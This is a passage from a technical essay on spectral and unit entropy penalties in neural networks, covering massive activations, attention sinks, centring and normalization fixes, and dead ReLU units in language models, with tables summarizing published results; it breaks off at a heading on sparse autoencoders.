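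Rounding matters here because the value along the small direction is a difference between two large numbers. If U₁ and U₂ instead have separate units, with standard deviations 1.41 and 0.03, the spectral entropy is the same, but U₂ keeps its full relative precision because floating-point rounding is relative to the size of each number.

Noise of a fixed size sets a firmer limit on how much information each direction can carry. If every unit receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a direction with variance v carries ½ log₂(1 + v/σ²) bits about the input.

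| Standard deviation of the noise | Direction with variance 1 | Direction with variance 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.97 bits | 4.98 bits |
| 0.01 | 6.64 bits | 1.73 bits |
| 0.1 | 3.33 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 0.24 | 2.09 bits | 0.01 bits |

The last row uses the zero-entropy noise of Kirsch and colleagues. At that noise level, the squeezed direction is almost entirely lost, and the task loss will counteract the squeezing if the task needs that direction. As with shrinking, this only works if the noise reaches the later layers.

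Many spectral penalties also allow an easier way to put nearly all the energy in one direction. If the measure does not first subtract the average activation vector, adding a large constant vector to every activation concentrates the energy in that vector's direction. Adding 20 to the first unit in the four-input example lowers the uncentred spectral entropy from 0.72 bits to 0.025 bits. The next layer's bias can cancel the addition. A normalization step in between gives limited protection, because a large constant makes all the vectors nearly equal in length, so normalization multiplies them all by nearly the same number.

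### Small directions in trained networks

There is good evidence that language models use directions with little variance. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) took six models from the open Pythia and OLMo-2 families and either removed the directions of greatest variance or kept only those. They then tested the models on SciQ, a set of four-option multiple-choice science questions.

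| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 83.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 97.0% | 30.8% |

On one benchmark, removing the 50 largest directions made almost no difference to the models' performance, and keeping only the ten largest left them no better than guessing. A spectral entropy gives most weight to the largest directions, which these models could do without on this benchmark but may need for other tasks.

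In other experiments, directions do disappear. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, trained a text model to predict its own internal representation of hidden words from the words around them. Like the speech encoder above, it can make its targets easier to predict by discarding information. On validation text, its effective rank stayed near 4.7 out of 1,024 for several thousand steps, rose sharply, and then collapsed to 1.57. On the training text, it rose to about 500 at the same time, so measuring only the training data would have suggested the opposite.

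In a separate run with a smaller network and more text, the same method produced representations that scored at chance on both a two-way sentiment task (50.0%) and a three-way inference task (33.3%). BERT, a standard text model, scored 81.9% and 59.7% after training on the same amount of text. However, an image model that Dinh and Vo trained in a similar way remained stable with an effective rank of 4.7 to 4.85 out of 1,280, so a value that low does not by itself indicate failure.

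Representations can also shrink in scale while collapsing onto a few directions. *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (2026) trained small encoders on 300 pairs of paraphrases, with a loss that only penalized distance between the two outputs in a pair. The error fell to nearly zero, and the effective rank ended between 14 and 42 out of 64. For encoders built on GPT-2, the effective rank was 16 and the variance of the features was 0.006. Adding a term that rewards a large determinant of the covariance matrix raised the effective rank to 58.5 and the variance to 4,991. For Gaussian activations, this term rewards differential entropy, so it favours both more directions and larger activations. Effective rank alone would not have shown the change of scale in either case.

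*SADL* (2026) notes that training produces an exactly constant representation less often than it produces a concentrated spectrum, a vanishing scale or worse predictions. It compares the effective rank with that of a reference run with the same random seed, and states that a rank drop does not require the model to fail at the task.

### A language model with a spectral penalty

Yu's paper is the most direct test of a spectral entropy penalty in language modelling. Its stated objective is to minimize the sum of the entropies of all layers, subject to next-word prediction being as good as possible. This constraint gives prediction absolute priority, whereas the usual weighted sum allows worse prediction in exchange for lower entropy.

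The paper describes the collapse that Yu often saw with the weighted sum in one sentence, without figures, so it is hard to say what went wrong. If λ was large, the collapsed network may have minimized the weighted sum, which would then be the wrong objective. If λ was small, the collapse would be a failure of optimization. In the baseline model, for instance, the entropies of the eight layers that Yu later penalized add up to about 3.1. Removing all of that entropy with λ = 0.1 would lower the total loss by 0.31, which could not offset a larger increase in prediction loss. In either case, the worse predictions mean that the network lost information it needed or could no longer use it, so the collapse did more than compress the representations while preserving the network's function.

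Yu's solution, Gated Phase Transition, alternates between two phases:

1. In the memorization phase, the network minimizes only the cross-entropy. When the loss has stopped improving by more than a set amount for a set number of steps, the compression phase begins.
2. In the compression phase, the network minimizes a weighted sum of the cross-entropy and the spectral entropy. The phase ends if the cross-entropy rises by more than a set fraction above its lowest value in that phase, or if no layer's spectral entropy has improved enough for a set number of steps.

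The idea came partly from an observation about ordinary training. When Yu trained with cross-entropy alone, the spectral entropy still fell, and the gradients of the two quantities switched irregularly between agreeing and opposing each other. Yu compares this switching to the alternation of waking and sleep, in which the brain is thought to consolidate memories.

The main experiment in Yu's paper trained a 12-layer model on 0.73 billion tokens of web text, with the penalty on layers 2 to 9. The validation loss was 3.15, which is 4.8% lower than the 3.31 from ordinary training. Spectral entropy was 56% to 89% lower in the penalized layers, with an average reduction of 70.5%. The abstract gives the reduction as 50%, which doesn't match the table.

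In one of two smaller experiments, a small network learned two tasks whose gradients conflict. The gated method reached an error of 0.03 on both tasks, the same as training on a mixture, while a measure of how well the network separated the two tasks' representations rose from 4.11 to 8.08.

In the other, a model learned to multiply numbers of one to three digits and was then tested on numbers of four to six digits. The gated method lowered the loss on the longer numbers from 4.33 to 2.82 and the average spectral entropy by 47%. Assuming that Yu measured the loss in nats, as is usual, both models still did worse than guessing, because a model that gives all ten digits the same probability has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30. The gated model was less confident in its wrong answers. The loss was also unstable, so Yu used early stopping.

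### What the penalty could have changed

The gate ends the compression phase when predictions get worse, which protects against changes that destroy information but not against changes that preserve the function the network computes. If the network shrinks its activations along one direction and the next layer amplifies them again, the cross-entropy stays the same and the gate lets compression continue.

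The reported entropies are compatible with strong concentration in a few directions. In the baseline model they range from 0.13 to 0.61. If these values come from the printed formula and are in nats, every penalized layer had an effective rank below 2 before any penalty, in a model with hundreds of dimensions. If they are in bits, the effective ranks would be lower still, though Yu may have normalized the values in a way the paper doesn't describe. The gated model's layers range from 0.03 to 0.23. The layer described above, with 99% of its energy in one direction and 767 others still in use, would have an entropy of 0.12 nats, in the middle of that range.

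A 70% fall in entropy might mean that the model uses fewer concepts, or that an already dominant direction became more dominant. Yu's formula does not subtract the average activation, so a constant vector could cause the fall. It also does not scale the token vectors to a common length, so a single very large token vector could cause it too. The paper doesn't report the lengths of the token vectors, which would help distinguish these explanations, or any measure of interpretability.

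Squeezing alone leaves the loss unchanged, so it can't explain the lower validation loss. But the only comparison is with ordinary training. Without a run that alternates between phases but uses a different penalty, one can't tell whether the improvement comes from lower-dimensional representations, the alternation, or a change in how the optimizer updates the weights.

Yu's theorem doesn't settle this either. As mentioned earlier, it concerns the Shannon entropy of a discrete variable, while the training term is spectral. The proof has a further weakness. It starts from a known bound, in which the gap between training and test error is at most of the order of

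K log N / √N

for a representation with K possible values and N training examples. Yu then replaces K with 2^(αH), where H is the Shannon entropy and α is some number of at least 1 that makes 2^(αH) at least as large as K. The smallest α that works is log₂ K / H, and it depends on the distribution.

If a representation has four equally likely values, H is 2 bits, α can be 1, and 2^(αH) is 4. If one value instead has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, H is only 0.24 bits, but α must be at least 8.3, so 2^(αH) is still at least 4. The entropy is 88% lower, but the bound has not improved. It improves only if the number of possible values falls, which means the network must give some inputs identical representations.

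Squeezing doesn't do that. If every training example has its own vector, K is at least N, so the bound is at least on the order of √N log N, which is far too large to usefully limit the error. The case for a spectral penalty therefore depends on the experiments.

### When fewer directions help

Representations with few directions can be a real simplification, depending on the task. Most of the evidence comes from networks without an entropy penalty.

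In the language models that Li and colleagues studied, effective rank fell, rose and fell again during training. In the first fall, while the learning rate was still increasing, the models produced repetitive text that ignored the context. Effective rank then grew two- to threefold as the models' predictions came to resemble the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. In the second fall, unlike the first, the models improved, answering more factual questions that depend on longer contexts.

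Later stages of training also had mixed effects. Fine-tuning on instructions or human preferences raised the effective rank, which improved performance on data similar to the training data but made the models less robust on other data. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered the effective rank, which brought higher rewards but less varied answers.

Ye and colleagues studied networks for tabular data, such as house prices or census records. Among copies of a network trained from different random starting points, those with lower spectral entropy often performed better. They concluded that the representations contain redundant information, and built a module that maps them onto combinations of a small number of learned vectors. The module improved most of the networks they tried, usually by a little. Although the method aims for few directions, they had to add a term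 that pushes the learned vectors towards right angles to stop them from becoming copies of each other. The module also corrects for noise in the data and comes with a new output layer, so the improvement can't all be credited to compression.

Research on regression, where a network predicts continuous quantities, gives a clearer account of how much compression is too much. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Dong, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) compared the last hidden layer's dimension with that of the targets. In one task, a network predicted the six joint torques of a simulated running robot from 17 measurements of its position and movement.

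The study did not use effective rank, because effective rank can miss an important kind of collapse. Points on a circle have an effective rank of 2, but a single number, the angle, identifies each of them. Some of the collapsed networks in the study had features that similarly lay on a curve in a plane. Spectral entropy can therefore be too low, because it undercounts small directions that the network still uses, or too high, because it counts a curve as two dimensions.

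Dong and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension, the number of quantities needed to locate a point on a curve or surface. For each point, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If the points fill d dimensions evenly, this ratio exceeds 2 for a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of them, which is half on a line and one in 32 in five dimensions. The estimate for the running robot's six torques was 5.27, slightly less than six because the torques are not fully independent.

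The results depended on which side of the targets' dimension the features were:

- When the features had fewer dimensions than the targets, errors were high on both training and test data, and networks with more dimensions did better.
- When the features had more dimensions and the data were scarce or noisy, the test error was lowest where the two dimensions were about equal. Extra dimensions went into fitting noise.
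- When the features had more dimensions and there was plenty of clean data, the test error kept falling as the dimension rose.

If the features lie on a one-dimensional curve, the network can't reach every target on a two-dimensional surface, because the output layer computes a smooth function of the features and a smooth function can't spread a curve over a surface. Classification doesn't have this limit, since ten classes need only ten separate points. In classification, lower-dimensional features have tended to go with better accuracy.

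The study used no entropy penalty, and in most of the networks the compression came from weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. In Dong and colleagues' simplified model, where the features can take any value, even a tiny weight penalty confines the features to as many dimensions as there are outputs. This removes only the parts of the features that don't affect the output. As the penalty grows, it eventually removes the direction in which the targets vary least, and the network can no longer predict that part of the targets. A small increase in weight decay can be enough to turn useful compression into harmful compression, as happened on one robot-arm task with an increase of 0.0002.

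Dong and colleagues describe the link to test error as correlational, because they varied the dimension through weight decay, dropout and depth, which also change training in other ways. Their comparison suggests that anyone deliberately lowering the dimension of a regression network's representations could use the dimension of the targets as a reference point. Language models have no comparably simple target whose dimension one could measure in advance.

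## One very large activation can lower the entropy of a whole layer

A single input with a long enough vector can lower a layer's spectral entropy almost to zero, because the measure weights each direction by its energy. This can happen even if the other inputs' vectors stay the same. Many language models that were not trained for low entropy already contain such vectors.

### Massive activations

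Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "massive activation" in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* for an activation that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in its layer. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, the largest activation was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. A short sentence produced about 40,000 activations in that layer, of which at most four were massive.

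In this model, massive activations occur in the same two units for every text, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only on the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B they also occur on words such as "and" and "of". *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists examples from vision and speech models too.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested every vocabulary item as the first token in seven models, and at least 98% of the items produced massive activations. One or two early blocks add these large values to the residual stream, later blocks leave them nearly unchanged, and a few blocks near the end cancel them by adding the opposite values.

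The values also barely depend on the rest of the text. Across 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero in one layer, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. When they replaced the activations with their average values instead, accuracy changed by no more than 0.01 percentage points, so the model needs these activations only as constants.

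Massive activations are best known for their role in attention. An attention head's weights over the tokens must add up to one, even when the head has nothing useful to contribute. In that case, many heads give most of the weight to the first token, which adds almost nothing to the output. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and massive activations make it easy for the heads to single out.

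### Why one long vector is enough

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that a massive activation must lower the spectral entropy. Let the rows of Z be the vectors of the tokens in one text, with z₀ for the first token and zᵢ for the others. The theorem uses these quantities:

- M = ‖z₀‖² is the energy of the first token.
- R = Σ ‖zᵢ‖², summed over the other tokens, is their total energy.
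- θᵢ is the angle between z₀ and zᵢ.
- α = (1/R) Σ ‖zᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ is the share of the other tokens' energy that lies along the direction of z₀. It is between 0 and 1.
- σ₁ is the largest singular value of Z, so σ₁² is the energy along the first principal direction.

The theorem states that

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

No direction contains more energy than the first principal direction, so σ₁² is at least the energy along z₀. The first token contributes all of its energy M along z₀, and every other token contributes ‖zᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ. These contributions add up to M + αR, so σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

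The total energy is M + R. If c = M/R, the first direction's share of the energy is therefore at least

p = (c + α) / (c + 1)

At most 1 − p is left for the other directions. The entropy is highest when they share it equally, so for a matrix of rank r,

S(Z) ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1)

in nats. Suppose that M/R = 100, α = 0 and r = 1,000. Then p = 100/101, or about 0.990, and the three terms are 0.010, 0.046 and 0.068. The entropy is at most 0.12 nats out of a possible ln 1,000 = 6.9, whatever the other tokens contain.

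| M/R | Highest possible entropy | Highest possible effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.15 nats | 63 |
| 10 | 0.93 nats | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.12 nats | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 nats | 1.015 |

All rows assume α = 0 and r = 1,000. In a text of 1,000 tokens, M/R reaches 100 when the first token's vector is about 316 times as long as each of the others. Each additional token adds to R but not to M, so the entropy can rise just because the text is longer.

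The theorem is stated for one massive token, but α also covers the case of several massive tokens that point the same way, since their energy counts towards the same principal direction. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found such tokens in a speech model, where the vectors of the 21st and 22nd tokens were closely aligned with that of the first.

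### Measurements in trained models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models with 410 million to about 8 billion parameters on 7,500 school maths problems. The length of the first token's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers, and the entropy fell at the same point. Layer-to-layer changes in the two quantities had an average correlation of −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models. LLaMA3 8B was an outlier because its first token's vector was very long in almost every layer, which left few changes to correlate. The researchers plotted the entropy bound for two models, and it nearly matched the measured entropy in the middle layers of both.

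Gemma 7B reached the same result in a different way. All its token vectors start out long, and the early layers shorten every vector except the first. This raises M/R by lowering R, so spectral entropy falls because most of the activations shrink.

To test the cause, the researchers removed what the first feed-forward layer of LLaMA3 8B adds to the first token. (A feed-forward layer processes each token separately.) The entropy then stayed at about 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations arise in more than one stage, and the compression disappeared only when the researchers removed all the stages.

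The units of these values are unclear, because the text gives them in bits but the captions label them normalized entropy. If they are in bits, even the altered model has an effective rank of only about 1.4. If they are fractions of the maximum entropy, the altered model's entropy is about half the maximum.

### Compression or a measurement effect?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think the compression has a role in computation. In their account, the early layers mix information between tokens. The massive activations then create attention sinks, which stop the mixing, and the middle layers work on compressed representations. The last layers bring the tokens' representations back to similar lengths and refine the prediction of the next word. As evidence, they report that representations from the middle layers give the best results as inputs to a simple classifier and on 32 tasks that involve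 comparing or sorting texts. Next-word prediction keeps improving up to the last layer.

We can't conclude from a layer's entropy alone that the other tokens became simpler. In the LLaMA3 experiment, the intervention changed only the first token's vector at the layer where it was applied, so any difference in entropy at that layer comes from that token. In later layers, the other tokens may change too, because they attend to the first one.

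The evidence on the quality of the middle layers is also mixed. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether each layer places a sentence closer to a paraphrase than to a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. The models did poorly at 40 to 60% of their depth, where entropy was near or just past its lowest point. A linear classifier was also worst at identifying the original word from the middle layers. The best representations came later, once entropy had begun to rise. The two groups mostly used different models and tests, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But one model in Rizwan and Haider's study had the same dip in performance while its entropy stayed roughly constant, so the dip doesn't depend on low entropy.

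Sun, Canziani and colleagues give the best evidence that the size of a massive activation is a poor indicator of how well a model works. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time.

| Change | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 520 |
| an element-wise squashing function in place of normalization | 10.0 | 153 |
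| a learned gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 202 |
| no weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 |
| no training loss on the first 1,024 positions | 10.1 | 38,470 |

The last model's largest activation is ten times that of the first, but the two models have the same perplexity. The paper doesn't report entropies. If the other token vectors have similar lengths in both models, M/R is about 100 times higher in the last one, so its spectral entropy would be lower even though it predicts equally well.

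This is consistent with the collapse in accuracy when researchers set massive activations to zero in a trained model, which relies on the constants it has learned. A model trained with a different design can learn another way to perform the same function.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations to a single layer in each model, the seventh in Qwen3-4B, where normalization and the feed-forward layer together enlarge the first token's vector. After that layer, the vector points in nearly the same direction for every text, which they argue makes attention less responsive to the input. To counter this, they set the coordinates that the normalization step weights most heavily to zero before the first token enters attention.

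Masking 10% of the coordinates raised the average score of a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9, but masking all of them lowered it to 37.9. Masking the coordinates with the largest activations instead was also very harmful. With Llama 3.1 8B, masking after fine-tuning slightly lowered all five scores, while masking during fine-tuning raised three and lowered two. The gains are small and uneven, and the researchers did not try the method in pretraining. At most, the results suggest that some models work slightly better when the first token is less rigid, whereas a spectral entropy penalty would encourage the opposite.

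### What an entropy penalty would reward

None of these studies trained a model with an entropy penalty, so what follows is inference from the formulas and from how transformers work.

A network can lower a spectral penalty by lengthening one token's vector. In the table of bounds, making the first token ten times as long raises M/R from 1 to 100. If the other tokens' energy is spread evenly over the remaining 999 directions, the entropy falls from 4.15 to 0.12 nats. With λ = 0.1, this lowers the total loss by 0.40.

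The large activation could make predictions only slightly worse. Most current language models normalize the input to each block, which cancels the vector's extra length. Later blocks' additions to that token do have less effect, but this matters little if the token mostly serves as a constant. The last blocks can also cancel the large values before the output, as they already do in ordinary models.

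The change to the weights needed to produce a very large activation may also be small. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that in each of six models, a single input coordinate of one feed-forward layer controls the massive activations. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it is coordinate 894. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 at this coordinate and absolute values below 2 at all the others. When they fed random vectors into the layer, moving the largest value to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to either of two other coordinates did not.

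When this coordinate is large, the output grows with the square of the coordinate and is almost entirely a multiple of one column of the layer's output weights. A network could therefore enlarge the massive activations by scaling up that column. It is unknown whether gradient descent would do this under a penalty, and Yu's results don't show whether it would.

A penalty on the entropy of activation shares has a similar weakness, but to exploit it the network has to enlarge a unit instead of a token. This entropy is computed across the units for each input and then averaged over inputs, so one very long vector affects only one term in the average. A unit that is large for every input lowers all the terms. If one unit in a layer of 1,000 is always 100 times as large as the sum of the others, the bound above applies with p = 100/101, and the share entropy is at most 0.12 nats for every input.

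If the large value is constant, the bias of the next linear map can cancel it, as in the earlier example with letters. The other 999 units can keep all their information, even though each input appears to activate only one unit.

Mao and colleagues use this sensitivity to detect massive activations. For a vector with d units, their concentration degree is log d minus the entropy of the units' shares of the total squared activation. It is zero when all units have the same magnitude and log d when only one unit is nonzero. It therefore detects large units well, but training a network to increase it would reward a large constant unit as much as an informative one.

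The batch-average term in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* helps prevent this, because a unit that dominates for every input also dominates the average.

### Centring, normalization and dropping tokens

Three common adjustments to the spectral entropy each fix part of the problem. Centring subtracts the average vector from every vector. Per-token normalization scales every vector to length one. The third adjustment excludes the first token, or any token with a very long vector.

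Two changes to the four-input example, which has a spectral entropy of 0.72 bits, show the differences. The first adds a fifth input with activations (100, 0), like a massive token. The second raises the first unit's activation by 20 for all four inputs, as in the previous section.

| Adjustment | Fifth input at (100, 0) | First unit raised by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.005 bits | 0.025 bits |
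| centring | 0.006 bits | 0.72 bits |
| normalization | 0.63 bits | 0.026 bits |
| dropping the longest vector | 0.72 bits | 0.023 bits |
| centring, then normalization | 0.021 bits | 0.72 bits |
| normalization, then centring | 0.65 bits | 0.0004 bits |

Centring fixes only the problem caused by the raised unit, and normalization fixes only the one caused by the massive token. Applying both doesn't fix both problems, whichever comes first. If centring comes first, the massive token pulls the average towards itself, and subtracting that average moves all the other vectors to the opposite side. If normalization comes first, it makes the raised unit almost exactly 1 for every input, and centring then removes nearly all its variation. Dropping the massive token, then centring, then normalizing gives 0.72 bits in both versions.

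In a real text, centring removes even less of a massive first token. If one token in 1,000 is massive, subtracting the average removes only about a thousandth of its energy. Subtracting a separate average for the first position works better because the massive values are nearly constant there, but in LLaMA2-7B this would still leave deviations of around 141, about 700 times the median activation.

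Centring is more useful when many tokens share the large values. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites a finding by Cao and colleagues that in models with the Qwen3 architecture, the dominant outliers late in training come largely from the average vector. Centring subtracts that vector, so it would remove its contribution to the outliers.

Normalizing the token vectors to the same length gives each token an equal share of the energy, so one token in 1,000 contributes only 0.1%. But it also discards any information in the vectors' lengths, and a network can still lower the entropy by pointing many tokens in the same direction.

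Dropping the first token is enough for models like LLaMA2-13B, but not for LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral or the speech model, which have massive activations on other tokens too. A network trained with a penalty that ignored the first token might also learn to enlarge the second token's vector. A more general rule would drop every token whose vector is more than, say, ten times the median length. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a single vector just below that limit would have about 9% of the energy, but ten of them pointing the same way would have half.

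## Units that fall silent

A unit whose output is the same for every input has zero entropy. A network penalized for the sum of its units' entropies can therefore lower the penalty by switching units off, regardless of what they represented. Units that stop responding are common in networks trained for sparse activations. Researchers can reactivate them in several ways, but a reactivated unit doesn't necessarily represent anything meaningful.

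### What silence takes out of the sum

If unit i falls silent and the other units don't change, the sum H(Z₁) + H(Z₂) + … falls by H(Zᵢ). The layer's joint entropy falls only by the part of H(Zᵢ) that the other units don't determine, which may be zero.

Suppose a layer of three on/off units receives four equally frequent inputs, A, B, C and D. Unit 1 is on for A and B, unit 2 is on for A and C, and unit 3 is a copy of unit 1. The units' individual entropies sum to 3 bits, and their joint entropy is 2 bits. Silencing either unit 2 or unit 3 lowers the sum to 2 bits. Silencing unit 3 loses no information about the input, but silencing unit 2 makes A indistinguishable from B, and C from D.

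In *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks*, Gilpin (2020) measured each layer's joint entropy and the sum of its units' entropies in networks that predict the next state of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update by a fixed rule. Each network had 12 hidden layers of 100 ReLU units, and there were 512 possible inputs. Gilpin counted a unit as on if its output was not zero, and noted that dead units therefore add nothing to the entropy. With simple rules, the joint entropy rose along with the sum. With complicated rules, many layers reached the maximum joint entropy of 9 bits, where every input has its own pattern, and further activity raised only the sum. A penalty could presumably silence some units in those layers while still leaving every input with its own pattern.

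Language models seem to have spare units too. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) cites a finding by Dalvi and colleagues that language models can keep 97% of their accuracy with only 10% of their neurons.

### Why a ReLU unit stays off

A ReLU unit computes z = ReLU(w·x + b) and passes it on through an outgoing weight v. If L is the loss and y is the sum that the next layer receives, the gradients for one input are

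∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂z) × x if w·x + b > 0, and zero otherwise

∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂y) × z

If the unit is off for every input, both gradients are always zero, and so is the gradient for b. The task loss therefore can't revive the unit, even if doing so would greatly reduce the loss. Weight decay doesn't help either, because shrinking w and b by the same factor leaves the sign of w·x + b unchanged. The unit can come back if earlier layers happen to change x enough, but no gradient through the unit pushes them to do so.

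Most current language models use smoother activation functions, as *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) points out, so their activations are rarely exactly zero. One is SiLU, which multiplies x by the sigmoid of x. Its slope is small but nonzero for strongly negative inputs, so a unit can recover. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization* found few dead neurons in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and suggests that SiLU may be the reason. A SiLU unit still has zero binned entropy if all its outputs fall in the same bin.

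### The push against rare units

For a unit that is on for a share p of the inputs, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and its derivative is

dH/dp = log₂((1 − p)/p)

| Share of inputs p | Entropy | Derivative | Entropy divided by p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.011 bits | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 bits | 6.6 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 bits | 1.2 | 2.9 |
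| 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 bits | −1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.011 bits | −10.0 | 0.011 |

The same small decrease in how often a unit is on reduces the penalty about eight times as much for a unit that is on for one input in 1,000 as for one that is on for 30% of inputs. The rarely active unit may represent an uncommon language or a rare disease.

The last column shows how useful such a concept must be for its unit to stay active. Suppose a unit is on exactly when a concept occurs, and reduces the task loss by g bits each time. Silencing it raises the average task loss by pg and lowers the penalty by λH(p), so silencing it reduces the total loss if g is less than λH(p)/p. With λ = 0.1, this threshold is 0.29 bits for a concept that occurs in 30% of inputs and 1.14 bits for one that occurs in 0.1%. An L1 penalty has no such bias against rare concepts, because each activation of a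 given size adds the same amount to the penalty however rare it is.

Units that rarely fire fall silent slowly. If the network controls a unit's firing probability p through a sigmoid, p = σ(θ), then the entropy's gradient with respect to θ is p(1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/p). This is 0.26 bits at p = 0.3 but only 0.01 at p = 0.001. The gradient of the task loss shrinks by the same factor p(1 − p), so the sigmoid slows the change in p without affecting which of the two gradients is larger.

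Reactivating a silent unit raises the entropy penalty much more than extra firing by an active unit. In a batch of 512 examples, a silent unit that fires once adds 0.020 bits to the penalty, while a unit that is already on for 30% of the batch adds only 0.002 bits by firing on one more example.

When a unit is on for more than half of inputs (p > 0.5), the penalty pushes it towards being always on. A unit that is on for 99.9% of inputs marks rare exceptions by turning off, and the layer loses that signal if the unit stays on. Counts of dead units usually miss this because they include only units that never fire. An always-on ReLU unit passes on every gradient, so it isn't stuck the way a dead one is, and its magnitude can still carry information.

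### When the surviving units take over

A network can also silence units without losing any distinction between inputs, by encoding the inputs as patterns across fewer units. In the layer from the first section, each of 64 equally frequent inputs has its own unit. Each unit has an entropy of 0.116 bits, so the sum is 7.4 bits. Six units, each on for half of the inputs, are enough to give every input its own pattern. The other 58 units can then fall silent, which lowers the sum to 6 bits. The joint entropy is 6 bits in both cases.

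The entropy penalty is lower for six units that each respond to 32 different things than for 64 units that each respond to one. A penalty on the number of active units would be lower for the 64 units, because only one of them is active per input, compared with an average of three of the six.

Units that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes attempts at Anthropic to prevent them by training models to have sparse activations, in some cases with only one unit active at a time. The units remained polysemantic. The paper explains this using the example of a single on/off unit and four equally frequent features, A to D, each predicting a different next token. If the unit fires only for A, the best possible loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82 nats. If it fires for A and B, the best possible loss is lower, at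 ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

Adding an entropy penalty to this example doesn't help:

| The unit fires for | Task loss | Entropy | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.39 nats | 0 nats | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| A | 0.82 nats | 0.56 nats | 1.11 | 1.67 |
| A and B | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats | 1.04 | 1.73 |

In every row, the unit reduces the task loss by exactly its own entropy. The polysemantic unit is therefore best when λ is below 1, and the dead unit is best when λ is above 1. No value of λ makes the unit with one clear meaning the only best solution. Bricken and colleagues note that the argument depends on the cross-entropy loss, and that models trained on squared error may not have this problem.

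### Silent units in language models

The best recent figures come from an L1 penalty, not an entropy penalty. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained language models with ReLU gates and penalized the average absolute activation in the feed-forward layers to make the models faster. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without the penalty, an average token activated 911 of the 5,632 hidden units in each layer.

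| Training | Active units per token | Cross-entropy | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| L1 penalty, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |
| the same, with dead units reinitialized | 29 | 2.298 | 46.6% |
| L1 penalty raised gradually to 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 108 | 2.293 | 45.9% |

With the penalty Cetin and colleagues recommend, 2 × 10⁻⁵, more than 30% of the units were dead, meaning they did not fire once in a training step of about a million tokens. Most died within the first 1,000 of 30,000 steps, and stronger penalties killed more units. Shrinking the activations can't explain this, because multiplying a ReLU unit's activations by a positive number never turns it off.

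Cetin and colleagues almost eliminated dead units by reinitializing them. After every step, they replaced the gate weights of each dead unit with 90% of their old values plus 10% random noise. The cross-entropy did not improve, so the model had apparently performed about as well without these units. The dead units may have been redundant, or the remaining units may have taken over their function. Loss, accuracy and speed don't show which was the case, or whether the revived units represented anything. Starting without a penalty and raising it later also prevented most deaths, but the number of active units then grew during training.

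Average loss also barely reflects rare concepts. If a distinction matters for one token in 1,000 and lowers the loss on that token by 1 nat, removing it raises the average loss by only 0.001 nats. The penalty raised the cross-entropy by 0.042 nats, about as much as removing 40 such distinctions would.

### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

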